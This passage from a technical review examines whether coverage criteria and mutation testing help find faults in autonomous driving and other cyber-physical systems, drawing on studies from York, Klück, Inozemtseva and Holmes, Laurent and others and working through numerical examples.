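Chance cannot explain a gap this large. However, Proma's mutation score counts every drive separately. Under the usual definition, a mutant counts as killed if at least one test kills it, so the ten random drives killed four of the five mutants (80%) and the ten guided drives killed all five. The guided drives killed mutants much more consistently, but as a suite they exposed only one more fault.

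The guidance selected situations by risk rather than by how well they covered the space. It used fuzzy logic, which allows a tunnel to be partly "narrow" and partly "medium", to combine expert rules into a risk score between 0 and 1. The generator then ran only situations that scored above 0.7. According to Proma, Bin Firoz and Paterson (2026), in *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain*, many situations that sharp cut-offs would label high risk become medium risk under gradual boundaries. A suite chosen this way concentrates on one part of the space and could kill every mutant while leaving most situations untested. The result is therefore evidence for targeting risk rather than for spreading tests widely.

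The study also reports no drives with the unmutated controller. High-risk situations include dark, narrow tunnels, and the drone in the 2025 study had crashed in the dark without any fault. If the unmutated drone fails in most high-risk situations, a mutant that changed nothing would score almost as well as these did. Five quite different mutants all died in nine or ten drives, which is suspicious. But the last mutant survived all ten random drives, so background failures can't be very common across the whole space. Ten drives with the unmutated controller in high-risk situations would have done much to show whether the mutations caused the failures.

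### Covering combinations of conditions

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tried a stricter kind of coverage on two prototype emergency braking systems. They based the test conditions on the protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. A test can include up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, at various speeds and positions.

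A combinatorial suite of strength t contains every valid combination of values for every set of t parameters. Covering all pairs (strength 2) took 978 tests, and covering all triples (strength 3) took 21,418. Klück and colleagues compared these suites with ten random suites of 978 tests and ten suites from a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from random tests, keeps those that bring the car closest to a collision, and recombines them.

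Klück and colleagues report that the strength 3 suite found all the types of faults, while random and search-based suites did not always. These "faults" are five kinds of crash, not seeded defects. The five are hitting the vehicle in front, and a front or side collision with either the first or the second pedestrian. A single defect, such as braking too late, could cause several kinds of crash, and different defects could cause the same kind. The table, compiled from the published counts, shows how many of the five kinds each suite produced.

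| Suite | Tests | Kinds of crash, system 1 | Kinds of crash, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (ten suites) | 978 each | 2 to 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Search-based (ten suites) | about 900 to 1,020 each | 2 to 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Combinatorial, strength 2 | 978 | 4 | 5 |
| Combinatorial, strength 3 | 21,418 | 5 | 5 |

The first three rows are the fair comparison because their suites are about the same size. The strength 2 suite, which covers all pairs, did modestly better than the random suites. Only one of the ten random suites matched it on the first system, and none did on the second. But there was only one strength 2 suite, and its fifth kind of crash on the second system occurred in a single test.

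The strength 3 suite had 22 times as many tests as a random suite, which may fully explain its success on the first system. The rarest crash on that system, hitting the vehicle in front, occurred in 2 of the strength 3 suite's 21,418 tests. It also occurred in 1 of the 9,780 tests in the ten random suites, about the same rate. Together, the random suites produced all five kinds of crash on this system with less than half as many tests.

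For the second system, by contrast, 286 tests (1.3%) in the strength 3 suite ended in a front collision with the second pedestrian. At that rate, the 9,780 random tests should have produced about 130 such crashes, but they produced none. The combinatorial suite must therefore have contained many more tests of some dangerous type. Klück and colleagues credit the suite's structured coverage of the whole space, but they left the analysis of which combinations caused the crashes to future work. The tool that generated the suite may instead have repeated a dangerous value, since it can include every combination at least once and still use some values far more often than others.

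The search-based suites produced many failures, but with little variety. They averaged about 400 failed tests on the second system, compared with 34 for the random suites, yet the vehicle never hit the second pedestrian head-on in any of them. Once the algorithm finds an easy way to cause a crash, it generates similar tests.

### Rival explanations for the York results

At least one other guided method has also failed to outperform random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated a study in which a test generator that learned by trial and error had beaten random testing. The replication did not confirm the advantage, but a redesigned generator with a deep neural network did outperform random testing. A poor result for one guided generator may therefore reflect its design rather than the idea behind it. The results of the three car experiments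 have at least five possible explanations, some of which fit better than others.

The 2021 and 2023 experiments ran too few drives to detect a moderate difference. That does not explain the 2019 result, which comes from almost 2,000 maps across the five repetitions and shows a difference that is probably real but small.

The faults in the 2019 experiment were too easy to find, and a handful of maps was enough to reveal all seven. Proma and Alexander tried to fix this by using milder faults, but a milder fault does not necessarily need an unusual situation to expose it. If heavy rain is enough to lower the network's confidence, random testing will find the fault easily, since about 17 of 100 random drives fall into the wettest of six bins. Coverage guidance becomes useful when a fault needs a combination of conditions that random drives seldom include.

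Even then, the generator that both junction studies used would probably not have helped. Suppose a crash requires one particular bin on each of three weather axes. One random drive in 216 has that combination, so 100 drives have a 37% chance of including it. The guided generator has about the same chance, because it balances each axis separately and the three bins still coincide only at random. The weak criterion therefore explains the junction studies' results better than easy faults do, since harder faults alone would not have changed the outcome. Covering all pairs would need at least 72 drives, because there are 72 combinations of a junction encounter and a bin on one weather axis. A suite of about 100 drives might therefore have covered every pair, instead of the 87% expected from random generation.

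The 2019 generator used full combinations of its axes, but those axes had little to do with the faults. Hawkins and Alexander chose the three distances mainly because they were easy to understand and implement, and they acknowledge that many different maps can share the same distances. None of the axes describes traffic or the shape of the road, although two of the faults appear only while overtaking. Dividing a space into cells helps only if failures cluster in some of them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario-based testing nor accumulating random miles is always better.

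Sometimes tests miss part of a system's behavior because they don't vary the car's own settings. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes tests of the planner in Baidu's Apollo that never reached its "creep" stage at junctions. The planner skips that stage if the car moves off above a certain speed after stopping, and the car's configured settings always put it above that speed. Varying the weather and traffic would therefore not have exposed a fault in the creep stage.

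Hawkins and Alexander put much of the blame on the immaturity of their car. Both York cars had accidents in about 30% of fault-free drives, and testers hardly need unusual situations to expose the faults of a car that fails so often in ordinary ones. Klück and colleagues also think that random testing may be enough early in development. Their braking systems crashed in only about 4% of random tests, and covering all pairs produced at least as many kinds of crash as any random suite. This fits the idea that coverage helps on more mature systems. But their experiment also used a stricter criterion than the junction studies and counted kinds of crash instead of seeded faults, so it can't show that maturity made the difference. A direct test would seed the same faults in an early and a mature version of one driving system and run the same two generators on both.

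## Whether higher coverage goes with more faults found

The York experiments compared two ways of generating tests. Researchers can also build many test suites, measure the coverage of each, and see whether the suites with higher coverage find more faults. A positive correlation may seem to support any of three claims:

- Larger suites find more faults.
- Among suites of the same size, those with higher coverage find more faults.
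- Raising a suite's coverage causes it to find more faults.

Adding a test can't make a suite find fewer faults, so larger suites almost always find more, but this doesn't help testers choose a coverage criterion. To score existing suites, testers need coverage to predict fault detection among suites that take similar resources to run. Coverage helps them decide what to test next only if raising it leads the suite to find more faults.

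### How suite size creates a correlation

Suppose a situation space has 60 equally likely cells and testers choose drives at random. One fault causes a failure in 2% of drives in each cell. Another causes a failure in every drive in one cell and no drives in the others.

| Random drives | Average coverage | Chance of finding the fault unrelated to cells | Chance of finding the fault confined to one cell |
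|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 100 | 81% | 87% | 81% |

Detection rises with coverage by similar amounts for both faults, but coverage doesn't help detect the fault unrelated to cells. Larger suites have more drives, which fill more cells and also give that fault more chances to appear. Suite size is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both coverage and detection and makes them rise together even though neither affects the other.

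Among suites of the same size, higher coverage goes with a better chance of finding the confined fault, but not the unrelated one. A suite of 50 drives that fills 39 cells has a 65% chance of finding the confined fault, compared with 50% for one that fills 30 cells. Both have a 64% chance of finding the unrelated fault.

### The dispute over code coverage

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew random suites from the tests each program's developers had written, in sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where there were enough. They drew 1,000 suites of each size for each program, 31,000 in all, and measured each suite's code coverage and how many mutants it killed.

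They scored the kills in two ways. The raw score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. The normalised score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants whose changed line the suite executes. The table shows each score's correlation with statement coverage when they ignored suite size. The correlation is given as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

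| Program | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (office documents) | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure (compiler) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (dates) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlations always fell, generally to moderate for the raw score and low for the normalised one. Joda Time's fell to essentially zero, while Apache POI's raw-score correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. More demanding kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage. They concluded that low coverage can point to undertested code, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective and is a poor target.

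The normalised score is a harsh test of coverage because it removes the main advantage of executing more code. In an example adapted from theirs, suite A executes 50% of the mutants and kills 80% of those, while suite B executes 60% and kills 70%. Suite B kills more mutants overall (42% against 40%) but has the lower normalised score. The moderate correlations with the raw score are therefore more relevant to whether coverage helps testers find faults.

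The experiment also couldn't measure how well suites find faults that the developers' own tests miss. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that survived the developers' full test suite as equivalent, which removed up to 35% of a program's mutants. Better tests might have detected some of those.

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported that coverage did correlate strongly with the share of mutants killed. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that this 2014 study differed by comparing the complete suites of 250 Java projects instead of random subsets of one project's tests. Once its statistical model included coverage, adding suite size did not make the model more accurate. Inozemtseva and Holmes had already pointed out that this might only be because size and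 coverage are closely related, since a variable that largely duplicates another adds little to a model.

In the 2020 paper, Gopinath, Holmes and others argue that holding suite size fixed and calculating a correlation can be badly misleading.

### Why a low correlation can hide a useful criterion

In the 60-cell example, a suite's chance of finding the confined fault depends only on its coverage. But random suites of 50 drives nearly all fill between 30 and 39 cells, and each suite either finds the fault or doesn't, so the correlation between coverage and finding it is only about 0.08. If there were one such fault in every cell, the share of faults found would equal the coverage and the correlation would be 1. Coverage is equally useful in both cases, which differ only in the number of faults.

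Chen and colleagues give a formula for the highest possible correlation between a yes/no result, such as whether a suite finds a particular fault, and a normally distributed score:

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that find the fault, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum correlation is about 0.80 when half of the suites find the fault, 0.58 when 10% or 90% do, and 0.27 when 99% do. A correlation of 0.27 would usually count as weak, even though it is the strongest possible when 99% of suites find the fault.

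They illustrate the effect with a fault in the Closure compiler, using the share of mutants killed as the score. Of 6,068 available tests, 23 expose the fault. The chances in the table follow from those two numbers.

| Suite size, as a share of all tests | Chance of finding the fault | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.12 |

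The correlation falls as the suites grow because almost all of the larger suites find the fault, leaving hardly any difference for the score to predict. The fall doesn't mean that killing mutants becomes a worse guide to whether a suite finds faults. The 2019 York experiment had the same ceiling effect.

This limit doesn't directly explain Inozemtseva and Holmes's results, because they counted thousands of mutants instead of recording whether a suite found a single fault. It matters more for driving systems, where experiments have seeded between three and seven faults.

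Another objection is that comparing only suites of equal size can remove part of the benefit of aiming for coverage. In the 60-cell example, the testers first chose how many drives to run, and that number determined both coverage and detection. But a developer may instead notice that some code is untested and write tests until it is covered. The larger suite then finds more faults partly because of its size, and an equal-size comparison leaves out that gain. The same correlations can arise in either case, so researchers can't tell from them which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance which causes they assume.

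They also object to measuring size by the number of tests, because a developer can merge ten tests into one, or split one into ten, without changing what the tests check or how long they take. They recommend comparing methods on running time or on the effort of creating the tests. Simulated drives can vary a great deal in length, which is a strong reason to match computing time, as Hawkins and Alexander did.

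### Choosing tests by coverage

Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to how people use a criterion. They took 231 real faults from Java programs, together with the developers' tests. For each fault, they drew tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new, until no remaining test added coverage. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared each suite, at every size as it grew, with the same number of randomly chosen tests.

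On average, tests chosen for coverage were more likely to expose the fault than the same number of random tests. This is better evidence for using coverage to choose tests than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the selection rule and kept the number of tests equal. The faults were also real, so the result doesn't depend on whether mutants resemble real faults.

Suites with the same coverage can still differ in which faults they find. When the researchers reduced a suite that exposed a fault to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller suite was often much less likely to expose it. Once a suite has executed every line, running a line again with different inputs doesn't increase coverage. Stopping there is like testing a driving system with one drive in each cell, even though failures in a cell may depend on precise timing.

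### The York regression

Hawkins and Alexander's coverage-guided generator selected maps in much the same way. In a separate series of runs, they varied the number of candidate maps between 200 and 2,500, which produced suites with 38% to 68% situation coverage. They made five suites at each setting and ran every map with each of the seven seeded faults.

They then plotted coverage against the percentage of runs that found a fault and fitted a straight line. The fit was poor (r² = 0.168), with coverage accounting for about 17% of the variation in that percentage. They concluded that it was unclear whether improving situation coverage increases the number of faults found.

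However, the percentage of runs that reveal a fault is an average, so it need not rise when a suite grows. On the 216-cell grid, 38% coverage corresponds to 82 maps and 68% to 147. If 71% of runs in the smaller suite reveal a fault, and the 65 extra maps reveal faults at the same rate, the percentage stays at 71% while the number of detections rises from about 410 to 730. The line would slope upwards only if the extra maps had a higher detection rate than the first 82.

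The regression also couldn't separate coverage from suite size. Each map in a guided suite filled exactly one new cell, so coverage was the number of maps divided by 216.

Counting distinct faults would not have helped the analysis, because the seven faults were so easy to find that even a suite of 82 maps would almost certainly have exposed them all. The regression is mainly evidence about the quality of individual maps, and it suggests that maps from cells that filled later were not much better at exposing these faults.

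### Neuron coverage

Evidence linking neuron coverage and related measures to fault detection is weak. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, cite three studies that found no significant correlation between these measures and the ability to detect faults.

They also note that researchers mostly evaluated the measures with adversarial inputs, such as images altered to fool a network. A measure that responds to these inputs may give some indication of how robust a network is, but not of whether it handles ordinary images correctly. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise calls it "far from clear" that neuron coverage relates to correctness and safety in autonomous systems, and suggests that the measure may be too simple, like statement coverage in conventional software.

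Measuring neuron coverage requires access to the inside of the network, which testers of a complete driving system may not have. Neelofar and Aleti therefore looked for measures that need only a description of each test and its result.

### Measuring how widely tests and failures spread

Their method, instance space analysis, turns a test suite into a two-dimensional map. It starts with features of each test, such as speed, distance or the number of right turns, and selects those that best distinguish failed tests from passed ones. It then places every test on the map so that similar tests lie close together and the features change steadily from one side to the other. Neelofar and Aleti calculated three measures from the map:

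- the area that all the tests occupy
- the area where failures outnumber passes
- coverage, which is the area that all the tests occupy as a share of the area that possible tests could occupy

They used two existing collections of simulated tests, with 28,964 scenarios for Baidu's Apollo and 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. In each collection, 45% of the tests failed. An Apollo test failed if the car caused a collision or came too close to something, and a lane-keeping test failed if the car left its lane. From each collection, they built 30 samples of 2,500 tests and set the share of failures in each sample, from 5% to 75%.

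The area of the failing region correlated very strongly with the number of failures in both collections. The area of the whole suite hardly correlated with the number of failures, and the correlation for coverage was moderate but not statistically significant.

The result is strong partly because the area of the failing region is calculated from the failures. A sample with 5% failures has 125 failing tests to place on the map, and a sample with 75% has 1,875. The effect is strengthened by the rule that a part of the map counts towards the region only if failures outnumber passes there. If half of the full collection's tests in one part of the map fail, only about 6% of the tests there would fail in a sample with 5% failures, so that part would not count. In a sample with 75% failures, about 79% would fail and the whole part would count. The failing region would grow even if failures were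 scattered over the map at random.

Testers also can't calculate the area until they have run the tests and know which ones failed. They can use it to describe how varied the discovered failures are, but not to predict how many failures a suite they haven't run would find.

The weak results for total area and coverage are not good evidence against those measures either. All the samples had 2,500 tests, so suite size can't explain the results. But the researchers set the number of failures, so the experiment tested whether samples with more failing tests were also more spread out. There is no strong reason to expect that, because if failing tests cluster in one part of the map, replacing passing tests with failing ones could make a sample less varied. A fairer experiment would vary the coverage and then count the failures.

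Neelofar and Aleti compared four older diversity measures on the same samples. The average distance between tests had a moderate to high correlation with failures, but the correlation was not significant in both collections. Shannon's index, which ecologists use to measure the number and balance of species, correlated positively with failures in one collection and negatively in the other. The other two measures, based on data compression and standard deviation, showed no significant correlation.

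*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, a March 2026 follow-up by Neelofar, Aleti and three other researchers, predicts which individual tests will fail instead of scoring suites. The researchers used 6,122 lane-keeping tests, half of which had made the car leave its lane. Of the ten features they selected, road length had the strongest correlation with the result, at −0.71. Tests on shorter roads failed more often, even though longer roads give the car more chances to leave its lane.

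| Features used by the best model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle behaviour only | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Road shape only | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Precision is the share of predicted failures that were real, and recall is the share of real failures that the model predicted. The combined model uses features such as the variation in steering, which are available only during or after a drive, although the study presents it as a way to select tests without running them. The row for road shape is therefore the better guide to what testers could predict in advance. Its results are still good, and could help testers run the most dangerous roads first. But the roads most likely to cause a failure can include many near-copies, so accurate prediction is not evidence that covering a wider range of roads finds more faults.

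### Physical coverage and scene graphs

Other researchers have tried to define coverage so that two tests count as different only if the difference is likely to affect the car. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines sensor readings with the area the car could physically reach from its current position and speed. In three seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s could reach an obstacle 80 metres ahead, but a car travelling at 10 m/s could not. PhysCov ignores what the car can't reach and reduces the rest to a simplified shape. Tests that produce the same shapes add nothing to each other's coverage, even if one takes place beside a park and the other beside a factory.

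This addresses a weakness in the York grid, where distances on the map did little to predict what the car would meet. Hildebrandt and colleagues evaluated the measure on two automated vehicles in two simulators and report a "high-positive correlation" with the number of crashes found. That makes PhysCov one of the few coverage measures for driving systems with a reported link to failures. Suite size could explain some of the correlation, because longer suites collect both more shapes and more crashes. The study also counted crashes, which may far outnumber the faults that caused them.

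PhysCov describes the space around the car but not what occupies it. A pedestrian and a bollard of similar size could look the same, although a driving system should expect only the pedestrian to move. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses scene graphs, which list the objects around the car and the relations between them, such as a pedestrian close by on the left and a lorry ahead in the same lane. Images with the same graph count as one item, even if the colours and lighting differ.

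Woodlief and colleagues report that S3C was better than existing techniques at distinguishing the classes of inputs that cause failures in simulation. This result bears on the uniformity hypothesis, which must hold for one test per cell to be enough. One test per group is more informative if grouping inputs by graph separates those that lead to failure from those that don't. Good grouping is necessary for a useful criterion, but it doesn't establish that a suite with more graphs will find more faults than another suite that takes the same resources to run.

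Scene graphs are also easier to interpret than neurons. If no image in a dataset has a cyclist between the car and a lorry, a tester can see what is missing and create it. Woodlief and colleagues have since built a scene graph generator for the CARLA simulator, which they describe in *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (2025). *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* applies graphs to CARLA drives and to Argoverse 2.0, a collection of recorded traffic. Testers can search recorded traffic for missing scenes this way, but it can't show whether a different driving system would have failed in them.

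### Counting failures and counting faults

A hundred crashes may all have the same cause. Suppose a situation space has ten cells, and a fault in one cell makes half of the drives there fail. Two other cells each contain a different fault that makes a fifth of the drives there fail. One test suite runs all 100 drives in the most dangerous cell, and another runs ten drives in each cell.

| | All drives in one cell | Ten drives in each cell |
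|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% | 100% |
| Expected failures | 50 | 9 |
| Expected number of different faults found | 1 | 2.8 |

The suite with low coverage produces more than five times as many failures as the suite with high coverage, but the high-coverage suite finds nearly three times as many faults. The correlation between coverage and success is therefore negative if researchers count failures and positive if they count faults. Klück and colleagues' search-based suites similarly produced hundreds of failed tests on one braking system, but the crashes varied little.

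Neelofar and Aleti treat each failing scenario as a bug, but the 12,932 failing Apollo scenarios very likely come from far fewer defects. In the 2026 follow-up, the roads that made the car leave its lane tended to have a long straight followed by a sharp bend, so the car gathered speed and then had to steer abruptly. A large share of the roughly 3,000 failures in that collection could come from one weakness, such as not slowing down early enough before a bend, and correcting it might turn most of them into passes.

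*SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) describes a contest whose organisers assessed both how many failures each test generator exposed and how diverse those failures were. Li and colleagues argue that a test method should detect failures comprehensively, quickly and with few resources, and that many methods for driving systems rely on criteria that don't allow this.

Diversity measures the number of faults only indirectly, because one fault can cause different kinds of failure and different faults can cause the same kind. Sorting failures by hand also seems unreliable, since labellers in the WM-Cov experiment disagreed about duplicates. Developers can find out which failures share a cause by repairing that cause and rerunning the failed tests, but this takes a lot of work when there are thousands of failures.

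Seeded faults are much easier to count because each faulty version of the driving system has one known defect. Researchers can count that defect once, however many drives it ruins, provided they account for background failures. Counting faults can give a very different result from counting failed drives, as it did in Proma's experiment with the mine drone. But that experiment had five faults, so it could produce only six possible totals, from zero to five. Studying how detection changes with coverage requires many more faults than the driving experiments have used.

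## Mutation as the adequacy criterion itself

Testers can also use mutation as the adequacy criterion itself, rather than to judge other criteria. They create mutants of the driving system and add tests until the suite kills every non-equivalent mutant. The mutation score measures how close a suite comes to meeting this criterion.

The main advantage is that a surviving mutant shows testers what to add. If a mutant removes cyclists from the planner's input and no test result changes, the suite lacks a drive in which a cyclist affects what the car does. An empty cell in a situation space shows that a combination of conditions is missing, but not whether the car would behave differently under those conditions.

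Mutants can also reveal weaknesses that code coverage misses. *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* (Kavak, Kilincceker et al., 2026) tests the method on control models from a company that makes ventilation systems. In one model, five tests reached 100% decision and condition coverage, but 16 of 89 mutants survived. In another, 21 tests killed 133 of 324 mutants, and the best single test killed 130, so the other 20 added only three. Some survivors may be equivalent mutants, because the counts include every mutant the tool produced, but the 20 tests would be just as redundant.

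The disadvantage is that the criterion is only as good as its mutants. If no mutant involves vehicle width, a test suite can kill them all without including an over-wide lorry.

### Covering the weights of a path planner

*A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) introduces a criterion of this kind for a planner supplied by an industrial partner. At every timestep, the planner lists short paths from the car to a grid of points ahead, calculates a cost for each path and chooses the path with the lowest cost. Six weights set by the designers determine the cost.

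| Weight | What it adds to the cost of a path |
|---|---|
| w₁ | An amount proportional to the maximum sideways acceleration |
| w₂ | A fixed penalty if sideways acceleration exceeds a threshold |
| w₃ | A fixed penalty if the car exceeds the speed limit |
| w₄ | A fixed penalty if acceleration exceeds a threshold |
| w₅ | A fixed penalty if deceleration exceeds a threshold |
| w₆ | A fixed penalty if the path curves too sharply |

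A test scenario s covers a weight if at least one other value of that weight would change the result of the drive:

M(PP_w(s)) ≠ M(PP_w′(s))

PP_w(s) is the car's path with the original weights, and PP_w′(s) is its path when only the weight in question has changed. M is whatever the testers compare, such as the path itself or the shortest distance to another object.

A hypothetical example shows when this happens. A car approaching a parked van can swerve around it, with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², or brake hard, with a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and a penalty for deceleration. If w₁ is 2 and w₅ is 8, the total is 2 × 3 = 6 for swerving and 2 × 0.5 + 8 = 9 for braking, so the planner chooses the lower total and swerves.

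| Change | Cost of swerving | Cost of braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | Swerve |
| w₁ × 1.5 | 9 | 9.5 | Swerve |
| w₁ × 2 | 12 | 10 | Brake |
| w₅ × 0.5 | 6 | 5 | Brake |
| w₃ × 10 | 6 | 9 | Swerve |

The planner's choice changes if w₁ rises above 1.6 times its original value or w₅ falls below 0.625 times its original value, so the drive covers both weights. It does not cover w₃, because a weight affects the choice only when the available paths differ in what it penalises, and neither path breaks the speed limit. If both paths broke it, their costs would rise by the same amount and the planner would still swerve.

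### Ten scenarios and 42 mutants

Because testers cannot try every possible value of a weight, Laurent and colleagues multiplied each of the six weights by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10 in turn, which gave 42 mutants. They then ran ten test scenarios, such as overtaking a parked car and turning at a junction, on the original planner and on every mutant.

They compared the drives with three oracles. The path oracle compares the car's position at each moment, the safety oracle its closest distance to other objects, and the comfort oracle its maximum acceleration. They set all the thresholds to zero, so any difference counted as a kill. The numbers of killed mutants in the table are sums of the published results for each multiplier.

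| Oracle | Weights covered | Mutants killed | Scenarios that covered at least one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 6 of 6 | 21 of 42 | 9 of 10 |
| Safety | 4 of 6 | 16 of 42 | 9 of 10 |
| Comfort | 4 of 6 | 7 of 42 | 3 of 10 |

Under the path oracle, the suite reached full weight coverage while half of the mutants survived, because killing one mutant per weight is enough to cover it. The speed-limit and curvature weights were each covered by a single mutant killed in a single scenario. In the speed-limit scenario, two objects crossed the road close in front of the car, and removing the speeding penalty let the car get away faster. Laurent and colleagues attribute the curvature kill to a weaker penalty allowing a sharper manoeuvre, but their results list the kill under a penalty ten times as strong, so either the explanation or the entry must be wrong.

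One scenario, in which the car drives straight ahead while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane, covered no weights under any oracle. Laurent and colleagues suggest removing such a test because it does not challenge the planner. That seems risky, because a faulty planner that braked for every oncoming vehicle would fail this test whatever its weights were.

A suite can also reach full weight coverage without much variety. Three of the ten scenarios are enough under the path oracle:

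- Two objects cross the road in front of the car.
- The car follows a slowing vehicle while a faster one approaches from behind.
- The car catches up with a slowing vehicle.

These three include no overtaking and no junctions. Laurent and colleagues accept that testers must cover traffic situations as well.

If no scenario covers a weight, the suite may be incomplete, or the weight may never influence the planner, which could itself be a defect. No general procedure can tell these cases apart.

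Laurent and colleagues use multipliers to disturb the planner and see which considerations affect its decisions. They state that these mutants are not meant to imitate faults, and they leave open whether suites with higher weight coverage are better at detecting faults.

### From weights to parameters

*Achieving Weight Coverage for an Autonomous Driving System with Search-based Test Generation* (2020) uses the criterion to generate tests for the same planner rather than to score them. Laurent, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) extended the idea in *Shake Those System Parameters!* to other systems that weigh several considerations against each other. They argue that simple tests can satisfy structural coverage of such a system while exercising only one type of decision.

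*Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty* (Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues, 2023) applied the broader criterion to a driving system called Autonomoose. Parameters include decision thresholds and the components of a cost function. A scenario covers a parameter if changing the parameter's value changes the simulation results. Because the simulator's results vary slightly between runs, the researchers ran drives several times and used statistical methods to decide whether two versions really differed.

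The abstract of the 2023 study reports that parameter coverage discriminates between scenarios and that suitable heuristics keep the amount of computation manageable. Neither result answers the question from 2019. A criterion can give scenarios different scores even if the scores have nothing to do with finding faults.

### Requiring a safety violation

Under weight coverage, a test counts as useful even if the mutant drives just as safely as the original. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023) set a stricter rule in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*. A test kills a mutant with respect to a property φ only if the original satisfies φ in that test and the mutant violates it. The first condition keeps testers from blaming a mutation for a failure that the original also has.

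Bartocci and colleagues tried the rule on two models, a car's automatic transmission and the controls for an aircraft's elevators. The transmission's property was that the vehicle must never exceed 120 mph or the engine 4,500 rpm. For each model, they built one test suite from varied random inputs and another by searching for inputs that made mutants violate the property.

| Model and suite | Ordinary mutation score | Property-based score |
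|---|---|---|
| Transmission, random | 100% | 53% |
| Transmission, search | 98% | 57% |
| Elevators, random | 89% | 47% |
| Elevators, search | 84% | 42% |

Most mutants were killed in the ordinary sense, meaning that at least one test changed their output, but only about half violated the property. Ordinary kills were easy because nearly every part of such a model runs in every test, and a wrong value easily reaches the output. A single test could kill every mutant that the random suites killed in this sense. The search did no better overall than random inputs, although it produced twice as many tests.

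Bartocci and colleagues checked whether the scores were low because the surviving mutants were harmless. They used a search algorithm that had the location of each mutation, and it found a property-violating test for every non-equivalent mutant, 47 in the transmission and 83 in the elevators. Four tests were enough for the transmission and 12 for the elevators, so suites much better than the low-scoring ones were possible. Testers could not use this algorithm to find real faults, because they don't know where those are.

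### Mutating the messages between modules

Neither approach reproduces a breakdown in communication between modules. In *Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Viganò, Cornejo and colleagues (2022) had already mutated messages to assess test suites for satellite software. They wanted to represent faults such as two components using different units of measurement, which small edits to code are unlikely to imitate. Their method separately measures whether the tests trigger a type of message, whether the mutation can be applied to its data, and whether the tests detect the change. Testers can therefore tell whether a test suite is missing a situation or has a weak oracle.

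In June 2026, Shin proposed a similar approach for driving systems, called safety-aware mutation testing. Its mutants alter messages between modules, sometimes only for a limited time, such as from second 2 to second 3 of a drive. Shin suggests choosing the alterations with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system rather than making each component reliable. Analysts state what the system must never do, identify commands that could make it do so in some circumstances, and look for the causes of those commands.

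Shin's example of a cause is that data about the vehicle ahead is missing. Built out into a full chain, it might look like this:

1. **Safety rule:** The car must not hit a vehicle in its lane.
2. **Unsafe command:** The planner maintains speed with a stationary vehicle ahead.
3. **Cause:** The vehicle is missing from the message that perception sends to planning.
4. **Mutant:** The vehicle disappears from that message for one second.

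Testers then run the mutant in a simulator and compare it with the original. In Shin's terms, a test kills the mutant weakly if the control module's output changes but the safety outcome does not. It kills the mutant strongly if the mutant violates a safety rule that the original satisfied. This definition of a weak kill is stricter than the usual one in mutation testing, which requires only a wrong value inside the program.

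Suppose the car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it perceives a stationary vehicle, so it needs about 19 metres to stop. A vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary one. The mutant hides the stationary vehicle for the first second, so the car travels another 15 metres before it brakes.

| Test | Original | Mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stationary vehicle | Drives on | Drives on | Not killed |
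| Stationary vehicle 50 m ahead | Stops 31 m short | Stops 16 m short | Weak kill |
| Stationary vehicle 30 m ahead | Stops 11 m short | Crashes | Strong kill |
| Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | Crashes | Crashes | Weak kill |

Only a distance between about 19 and 34 metres produces a strong kill. If the suite has no drive in that range, Shin proposes searching for one by varying conditions such as the weather and the movements of other vehicles. Once the suite strongly kills every killable mutant, testers use it to judge the original system, and any failures show what developers need to repair.

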